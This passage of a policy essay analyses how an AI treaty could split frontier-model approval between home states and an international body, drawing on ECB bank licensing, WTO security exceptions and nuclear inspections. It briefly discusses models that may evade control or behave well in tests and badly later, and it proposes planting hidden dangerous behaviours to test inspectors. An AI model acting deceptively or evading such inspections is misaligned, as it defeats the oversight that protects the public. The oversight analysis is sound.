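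The nuclear precedent suggests leaving weight security to the home state and having the international body check what developers and governments do with their models. Three differences between the nuclear and AI cases make it risky to copy this precedent uncritically.

A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so no inspector could discover the loss by counting. Plutonium also needs a great deal of skilled work before it becomes a weapon, whereas copied weights will run on any large enough cluster of suitable chips. And a state's wish to stop thieves does not guarantee that it will succeed. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. (Y-12 is a military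 site, so the convention would not have applied to it anyway.)

### Three ways to share weight security

A treaty could divide responsibility for a criterion that both reviewers claim by having the international body set a minimum that the home state may exceed. It could instead let the body judge the result and leave the methods to the state. Or the state could certify that a developer meets the standard, and the body could check the certificate.

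A minimum standard for weight security might limit how many people can copy the weights, require two of them to approve each copy, and cap how much data can leave the data center each day. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send them out over the network. A cap that low is realistic during training, when the data center has no customers to serve. An inspector could confirm the cap from the network equipment without seeing the weights.

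The home state could add stricter rules. Euratom's radiation standards work this way, and in 1992 the European Court of Justice confirmed that Belgium could set stricter dose limits than the directive required. Stricter dose limits protect workers without hindering inspectors, but stricter security rules can hinder them. A rule that only citizens may enter the data center would exceed the minimum but also keep out foreign inspectors who would check compliance. The treaty would need a clause like the one on managed access, so that stricter national security rules could affect how an inspection is done but not prevent it. A written minimum also becomes outdated quickly, and some companies would do no more than it required.

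A treaty that judges results avoids both a list that goes out of date and arguments about methods. It could require developers to be able to keep out a given class of attacker. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale of security levels that runs from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states' highest-priority operations. The international body might require the second-highest level for a particular model, and the home state could meet it with any combination of guards, hardware and vetting.

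It is hard to prove that the developer has reached that level. An absence of known thefts proves little, because a skilled thief leaves no trace. Test attacks are better evidence, but if ten independent attempts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty failures would lower that to about 10%. The attempts would also have to be as skilled as a real intelligence service's, and few governments would let foreign experts try to break into their leading AI company. The home state's own team could carry out the attacks while international observers recorded only whether they succeeded, but the observers would then have to judge whether the team had really tried.

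Under certification, the home state inspects the developer and gives the international body a signed finding. The body reviews the state's methods, visits a sample of sites under managed access, and asks questions. The body would check the finding for a particular training run before approving the run, unlike in the certification of regulators that Trager and colleagues propose.

National certification exposes the fewest secrets. A single international file describing every frontier developer's defenses would be a prime target for theft. Nuclear safeguards offer a way to avoid creating one. A state may ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, where it stays available for later checks. However, a government may certify a favored company too easily, and other governments may not accept the certificate. Biometric Update notes that governments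 have yet to settle whether one jurisdiction would recognize another's evaluation of a model.

Certification backed by a short minimum standard looks best for weight security. The home state suffers directly if someone steals its leading model, so it has more reason to be honest about this criterion than about a risk that falls mostly on foreigners. That reason is weaker when a company is racing a rival and good security would slow it down, and it disappears if the state itself plans to give the model to an ally. A few measurable requirements, such as the cap on outgoing data, would let the body check some of the state's security without relying on the state's opinion. Test attacks could add evidence, but given the figures above, a panel probably should not approve a run on that evidence alone.

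### Getting an inspector to the model

None of these arrangements works if export and clearance rules keep the inspectors out. The home state should be able to refuse some inspectors, but the treaty could require it to admit enough qualified ones. The treaty might give it 30 days to object to an inspector and let it reject no more than a quarter of the body's nominees. Iran's decision in 2023 shows why a limit on total rejections matters more than a rule about individual inspectors.

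Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of the approved organizations on an attached list from the US license requirement for Mythos 5. A government could exempt an international body's inspectors in the same way before an application arrives. The exemption should stay in force under an emergency order like the one of 12 June, because an independent opinion on a jailbreak would be most useful then.

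Strict two-key approval would also give the international body leverage that AISI lacked. AISI could only ask for access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released the model without granting it. If a binding second approval were necessary, a home state that kept inspectors out would delay its own company. But the body could misuse this leverage, as a reviewer could in the water permit cases, by asking for more information than it needed as a way to refuse. The treaty would therefore have to list the documents, tests and visits required for each kind of application, so that a home state could show it had provided them and the body could not keep adding to the list. It would still need a rule for cases where the state certifies that the weights are secure and the body, having seen everything on the list, does not believe it.

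## What happens when the two reviewers disagree

A treaty has to settle what happens if the home state certifies that a model's weights are safe from theft and the international body does not believe it. The right rule depends on how the reviewers disagree, and they can disagree in four ways.

In a separate refusal, one reviewer approves a training run and the other refuses it on a criterion that only the second reviewer judges. For example, the international body finds no catastrophic risk, but the home state refuses because the data center would take too much electricity from a nearby city. The decisions don't contradict each other, and nobody has broken a rule. The run does not start, which is how two-key approval is supposed to work.

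The other three situations are conflicts of law. In a rival judgment, the two reviewers reach different conclusions about the same risk. The home state's laboratory might conclude that a model would give a novice little help in making a pathogen, while the body's panel expects it to give a great deal. The run still stops, but the two official findings conflict. The company will want a court to decide which is wrong, and the home state may argue that the panel had no authority to overrule its laboratory.

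Both reviewers may approve a system but set incompatible conditions. For example, the international body might require a company to show its training logs to foreign inspectors when the home state's secrecy law forbids it.

The home state may take new measures after both reviewers have approved and training has begun. It might bar the international body's inspectors or move the project into its defense ministry. (In June the US Commerce Department took about a day to restrict two models already on sale.) If the home state stops the run, there is no conflict, because the treaty never obliged it to allow one. A conflict arises if the run continues without the checks that the international approval relied on.

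### How two authorities license a bank

Bank licensing in the euro area is the closest working model of two-key approval. Since 2014, a new bank there has needed the agreement of both its national supervisor and the European Central Bank (ECB). Article 14 of Regulation 1024/2013 sets out the procedure, and a later ECB regulation fills in the details. Both are reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026).

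Investors who want to open a bank in Portugal apply to the Bank of Portugal, which must tell the ECB within 15 working days. The Bank of Portugal then tests the application against the conditions in Portuguese law. If the application fails, the Bank of Portugal rejects it and sends the ECB a copy of the decision, which the ECB cannot overturn.

If the application passes, the Bank of Portugal drafts a decision to grant the licence and sends it to the ECB and the applicant. The ECB has ten working days to object and can extend this once by another ten in justified cases. It may object only if the application does not meet the conditions in European Union law. It must let the applicant comment first and give its reasons in writing. If the ECB does not object, the draft takes effect as its decision. The national supervisor must send the draft at least 20 working days before its own deadline,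 so the ECB can use all its time without making the decision late.

The ECB also treats silence as approval in its internal decisions. A draft from its supervisory board passes unless the Governing Council, its highest body, objects within ten working days. *Decision (EU) 2015/716 of the European Central Bank* (2015) gives council members at most five of those days to consider a draft, which leaves time to agree on an objection.

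EU governments divided the work this way because some of them had added their own licensing conditions to those in EU law. In practice the two reviews overlap. National law also contains the rules that carry out EU banking directives, so both authorities look at the applicant's capital, owners, managers and business plan. Either authority can reject an application over a weak business plan, so if they disagree about the plan, the application is refused.

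The two regulations also differ in wording. Under Article 14 the ECB can object only on Union-law grounds, but under Article 78 of its own regulation it must grant a licence when the applicant meets the conditions of both Union and national law. This could suggest that the ECB checks national conditions too. Article 14 should govern, because the ECB cannot use its own regulation to expand a power that EU governments gave it.

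A national supervisor can reject an application without the ECB's consent, so Mondaq's *Revisiting the ECB-SSM's Supervisory Guides on License Applications* goes too far in calling the ECB the "ultimate decision maker for all licensing decisions". The ECB says that it and the national supervisor "work closely together from the beginning", so they have probably dealt with most objections before the ten days start. The procedure may therefore run smoothly more because of this joint preparation than because of the legal division.

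The division caused trouble in February 2018, when the ECB concluded that ABLV Bank Luxembourg was failing or likely to fail and the authorities expected to wind it up under Luxembourg law. The next month a Luxembourg court refused to order its liquidation because the bank did not meet the national conditions. The ECB and the court reached different results because they applied different tests, and neither had made a legal mistake.

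Withdrawing a bank's licence also involves both authorities. A national supervisor that wants to withdraw one under national law must propose this to the ECB, which decides. The ECB can also act on its own initiative in cases listed in Union law, but it must consult the national supervisor first. If the supervisor explains that withdrawal would endanger financial stability, the ECB must normally wait. A similar rule in an AI treaty would reduce the harm from later national measures. The home state could stop a run at any time, but it would have to consult the international body before changing the inspectors' access.

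Countries outside the euro can join the system but have no vote on the Governing Council, so the regulation lets them leave over a disagreement. A non-euro member has five working days to object to a draft decision, and the council has five more to respond. If the council overrules the objection, the country can ask to leave at once and is not bound by the decision, but it cannot rejoin for three years.

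That exit is tolerable for banks, but in an AI treaty it would let a government leave on the day the body refused its leading company's run and let the run start the following week. A treaty could instead require a year's notice and keep the refusal in force during that year, though some governments would then decline to join.

### Five rules for one disputed application

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A applies to train a model with 10^27 operations. Training would take about 116 days on its 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. The international body has 30 days to review the application. On day 12 it offers approval on condition that at least two of its inspectors who are not citizens of A examine the weights at four points during training. The inspectors would look for signs that the model could evade control. On day 15 A's security ministry replies that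 A's clearance law allows only cleared citizens of A to see the weights of such a model. If the company rents its chips at $2 an hour each, every idle day costs it $4.8 million.

The treaty could let each reviewer decide only on its own list, as Article 14 does for banks. Loss of control is on the body's list and staff clearance is reserved to A, so both have acted within their powers. The body cannot do the check it considers necessary, so it refuses approval on day 30. This result is safe, and A keeps its secrets. But the company has lost up to $144 million in idle chips, even though neither reviewer objects to the run itself. Separate lists also let A limit how the body does its job, because A can widen its clearance law at any time, and a new danger may appear on neither list.

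Under another rule, the stricter requirement prevails. The ECB may set higher capital requirements for banks than national authorities do, and this works because both requirements are minimums. A bank with 12% capital also meets a 10% requirement. The rule also works for two maximums, such as radiation limits. It fails when one reviewer sets a minimum and the other a lower maximum. The body wants at least two foreign inspectors, and A allows none. No number satisfies both, and each side could describe its own rule as the stricter one. If A won that argument, the run would go ahead without the inspection, so the rule would have removed a safeguard.

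The treaty could also let the international decision prevail on listed risks. EU law has worked this way since 1964, when the European Court of Justice held that a member state's later statute could not override EU law. National judges must set aside national law that conflicts with it. In the hypothetical case, A would have to admit the inspectors. If A's parliament had already changed the clearance law, the inspectors could get passes in a few days and the body could approve the run before day 30. Otherwise, the data center's guards would follow the existing law and keep the inspectors out, and A would breach the treaty. This rule protects foreigners best when the body is right. It also gives foreign officials access to a government's most valuable secret, so states that expect to host frontier developers may refuse to sign.

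A joint panel could decide which list the question belongs to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar procedure for disputed inspections, which could take no more than 24 days. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the agency's concerns. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, so Iran could lose even with the support of Russia and China.

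If A's reply on day 15 started a 24-day procedure, the panel would finish on day 39, nine days after the review deadline, and the delay would cost the company about $43 million. The panel would also find that the question belongs on both lists, since looking at the weights is both a safety test and a security risk. The panel would be more useful if it could approve a substitute for looking at the weights. For example, A's own cleared technicians could load the weights while the inspectors sent the model test questions from another room. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, could confirm that the model under test was the one in training.

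Arms inspectors have used substitutes for full access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the trucks leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). Each side could check for banned missiles without touring the other's production lines. A model is harder to check from outside because it may behave well in tests and badly later. Inspectors who can study its internal workings might notice signs of this that don't appear in its answers.

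The last rule treats silence as consent, as in bank licensing. It would protect the company from a reviewer who never answers, but in the hypothetical case it would reward A for keeping the inspectors out, since the body could run out of time while it waited for access. The body would learn to refuse every incomplete application on day 29. The treaty could instead start the clock only once the application was complete, but the reviewers would then disagree about whether it was complete.

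When the ECB approves an application by not objecting, the national supervisor has already examined it in detail and recommended it. For AI, that recommendation would come from the government that most wants the run to succeed. Silence is therefore a reasonable form of consent only for small changes to a run that the international body has already approved, such as moving it to another building. If the body has not decided on a first approval, the treaty should send the application to a higher panel with a short deadline, and the run should wait for the panel's decision.

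The best combination is probably a separate list of refusal criteria for each reviewer, a short set of inspection rights that override national law, and a panel that can approve substitutes. Someone would still have to decide what each list covers.

### Who decides which list a question belongs to

The power to interpret the lists matters more than their wording. If A's security ministry has the final word, it can classify the inspection of weights as a clearance matter, and next year do the same with logs, test results and interviews. If the international body has the final word, it can read "loss of control" to include the company's hiring, its working hours and eventually its whole management. In the hypothetical case, the result would depend on who decides, even with the same treaty and the same facts. If A decides that the condition is outside the body's powers, and the body has to prove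 danger before refusing, the run goes ahead uninspected. If the body decides that the condition is within its powers, A must allow the inspection or lose the run.

The European Court of Justice has the final word on bank supervision in the euro area. A national judge may check that a European Central Bank (ECB) inspection order is authentic and that any use of force is proportionate, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that only EU courts may review the steps a national supervisor takes to prepare an ECB decision on who may own a bank. The case concerned Silvio Berlusconi's holding in the bank Mediolanum. This rule prevents national and EU courts from giving different answers about the same decision.

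A final answer can still take years. The ECB opposed Berlusconi's holding in October 2016, and the EU Court of Justice annulled that decision in September 2024, more than a year after his death. The company in the hypothetical case could train its model 25 times in that period.

National courts do not always accept the arrangement either. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers in a bond-buying program, although the European Court of Justice had approved the program in December 2018. The German judges said Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed the economic side effects. The ECB supplied documents that satisfied the German parliament. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and closed it after the government promised to respect the primacy of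 EU law. The EU survived this dispute over who interprets the limits of its powers because its governments had a great deal else to lose, and the members of a new AI agency would have much less to lose.

No equivalent court exists for an AI treaty. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The treaty would have to create its own tribunal, and the home state and the international body could each name some members. Neutral members would cast the deciding votes, so governments would argue about whom to appoint. The Iran agreement's commission had no neutral members, and one side had enough votes to control it from the beginning.

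The treaty must also say what happens while the tribunal deliberates. If the training run has to wait, a rival government can gain months by raising a weak objection about scope, as with the pretextual refusals described above. If the run proceeds, training may finish before the ruling. A wrongly delayed run mostly wastes money and time, but nobody can take back a model that has escaped its developer's control. Making the run wait is therefore reasonable when the dispute concerns a listed catastrophic risk, provided the tribunal must rule within about two weeks. In other disputes, the run could continue.

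### Whether national law excuses a breach

A's government might tell the international body that it would like to admit the inspectors but that its own statute forbids it. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a breach. The only exception, in Article 46, covers a state that agreed to the treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental rule about who had the power to sign it. A clearance law would not qualify. The United States never ratified the convention, but Article 27 reflects a customary rule that binds states outside it.

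Article 27 makes A responsible for the breach, but it does not change A's law or open the data center. The case of José Medellín, a Mexican sentenced to death in Texas, shows the difference. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell him and 50 other Mexicans about their right to consular help, and that American courts must review their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. In 2009 the International Court found that the United States had breached its obligations by executing him.

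American courts also apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. Congress could therefore pass a strict clearance law after the United States joined an AI treaty, and a US company would have to obey it. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, and other governments could protest or retaliate.

A treaty can reduce this risk by requiring each state to change its law before the treaty takes effect for it. The euro-area regulation does this for non-euro countries, which must first pass legislation obliging their supervisors to carry out the ECB's requests. An AI treaty could require a clearance law with an exception for the body's inspectors. A later parliament could still repeal the exception, but the repeal would be public, and the body could respond by suspending its approvals.

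### Who judges a claim of national security

A could avoid a breach if the treaty contained an exception for national security, and most governments would insist on one. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include matters concerning nuclear materials, the arms trade, and war or another emergency in international relations. The words "it considers" raise the question of whether anyone else may check the member's claim.

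A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first answered that question in 2019. From 1 January 2016, when the trade part of Ukraine's agreement with the EU took effect, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing the Ukraine–Russia border on their way to Kazakhstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia cited Article XXI to argue that the panel had no jurisdiction to consider the complaint further, according to the panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

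The panel disagreed, holding that the exception was "not totally 'self-judging'", as quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog. A panel could decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency and whether the state had acted during it. The state could largely define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be at least a plausible way of protecting them.

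The panel then ruled for Russia, finding that relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the transit ban was not implausible as a response. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), an article on the case, finds obvious economic motives behind the ban, and the ban's start date supports that reading. A plausibility test rules out absurd claims but not a pretext that fits the circumstances.

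In 2020 a second panel accepted most of Saudi Arabia's measures against Qatar, but ruled against its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing Qatari sports coverage, because it found no plausible connection between that refusal and Saudi security. In 2022 further panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminum tariffs, because the tensions it cited did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

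The United States has never accepted that panels may do this. The US trade representative's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* (2019) insists that each member has the right to determine "for itself" what its security requires. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that most other members, and every panel to have considered the question, disagree. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*, Canada took a middle position in the Russian case, arguing that each country should define its own security interests but had to do so in good faith. When the United States lost the steel cases, it appealed to a WTO appeals body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, partly because Washington had blocked new appointments. The rulings have therefore had no legal effect.

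Most trade lawyers may be right that tribunals can partly review security claims, but the United States, the state most likely to host frontier training runs, rejects the idea and has found a way to avoid the consequences. An AI treaty that depended on a tribunal overruling an American security claim would probably fail the first time a tribunal tried to do so.

Article XXI(a) lets a WTO member refuse to disclose information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The article does not require a war, an emergency or any other circumstance. According to *The Concept of National Security*, no panel has settled how this right fits with a panel's power to check security claims. The EU's founding treaties give member states a similar right. Euro-area banks cannot use professional secrecy to keep information from the ECB, but that rule covers customers' confidential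 information, not state secrets.

If the AI treaty copied Article XXI(a), A could lawfully refuse to show the weights to the inspectors, but that would not entitle A's company to approval. A trade treaty obliges states to let goods through, and the exception releases them from that duty. Under two-key approval, however, the run is forbidden until both reviewers agree. The treaty could therefore let A keep any secret without justifying itself, while the body could still refuse a run it could not check. Nobody would have to judge whether A's security claim was sincere, so this arrangement might work even with a government that rejects outside review of its security decisions.

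A serious weakness of the arrangement is that the body could demand access it did not need, knowing that A would refuse, and then block the run for lack of evidence. The agreed list of documents, tests and visits proposed above for overlapping criteria would limit this, and the tribunal would need to judge only whether a demand was on the list. The arrangement also does not address a later national measure unless the treaty requires training to pause when inspectors lose access. Even then, only the home state could physically make the company stop.

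### What would settle the choice

Negotiators could resolve many conflicts before anyone applied for approval. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. An AI body could similarly agree with each home state on how inspectors would examine a model. If several likely home states could make such agreements without changing their clearance laws, incompatible conditions would be a minor problem.

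The talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention suggest that it will be harder than that. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they failed partly over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. The article places AI computing somewhere between nuclear facilities and biotechnology, because large clusters of chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, but the computing done on them has many legitimate uses.

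The most useful experiment would test whether inspectors need to see the weights. Researchers could plant a hidden dangerous behavior in each of 20 models and give the models to two equally skilled teams, one with access to the weights and one limited to asking questions through a secure interface. If the first team found 17 of the behaviors and the second found 16, a home state could keep its weights secret with little loss of safety, and the hypothetical dispute would mostly disappear. If the second team found only six, secrecy would conflict with effective inspection, and the treaty would have to specify which takes priority. Twenty models would be enough to detect a difference that large, but not a small one.

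The ECB could help by publishing how many draft licences it has objected to since 2014, on what grounds, and how many applicants withdrew after it raised concerns informally. If most disputes ended during joint preparation, the drafters of an AI treaty should put more effort into shared testing teams and less into rules of precedence. If the ECB often objected on grounds that national supervisors considered their own responsibility, that would be evidence against relying on separate lists of criteria, even among governments with a common court.

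Governments' willingness to accept a decision on scope is harder to test. The Paris call on AI safety, which governments and companies endorsed in November, includes the possibility of pausing or stopping models. But it neither defines an international authority that could order a halt nor resolves the tension between independent testing and trade secrets, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

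Before using a tribunal for disputes over training runs, Washington and Beijing could let a joint panel decide whether an AI incident was serious enough that one government had to report it to the other. If both accepted a few rulings that went against them, a tribunal on what each reviewer's approval covers would be worth trying. If either refused to be bound even on incident reporting, the treaty should let each reviewer withhold its approval instead of relying on a tribunal.
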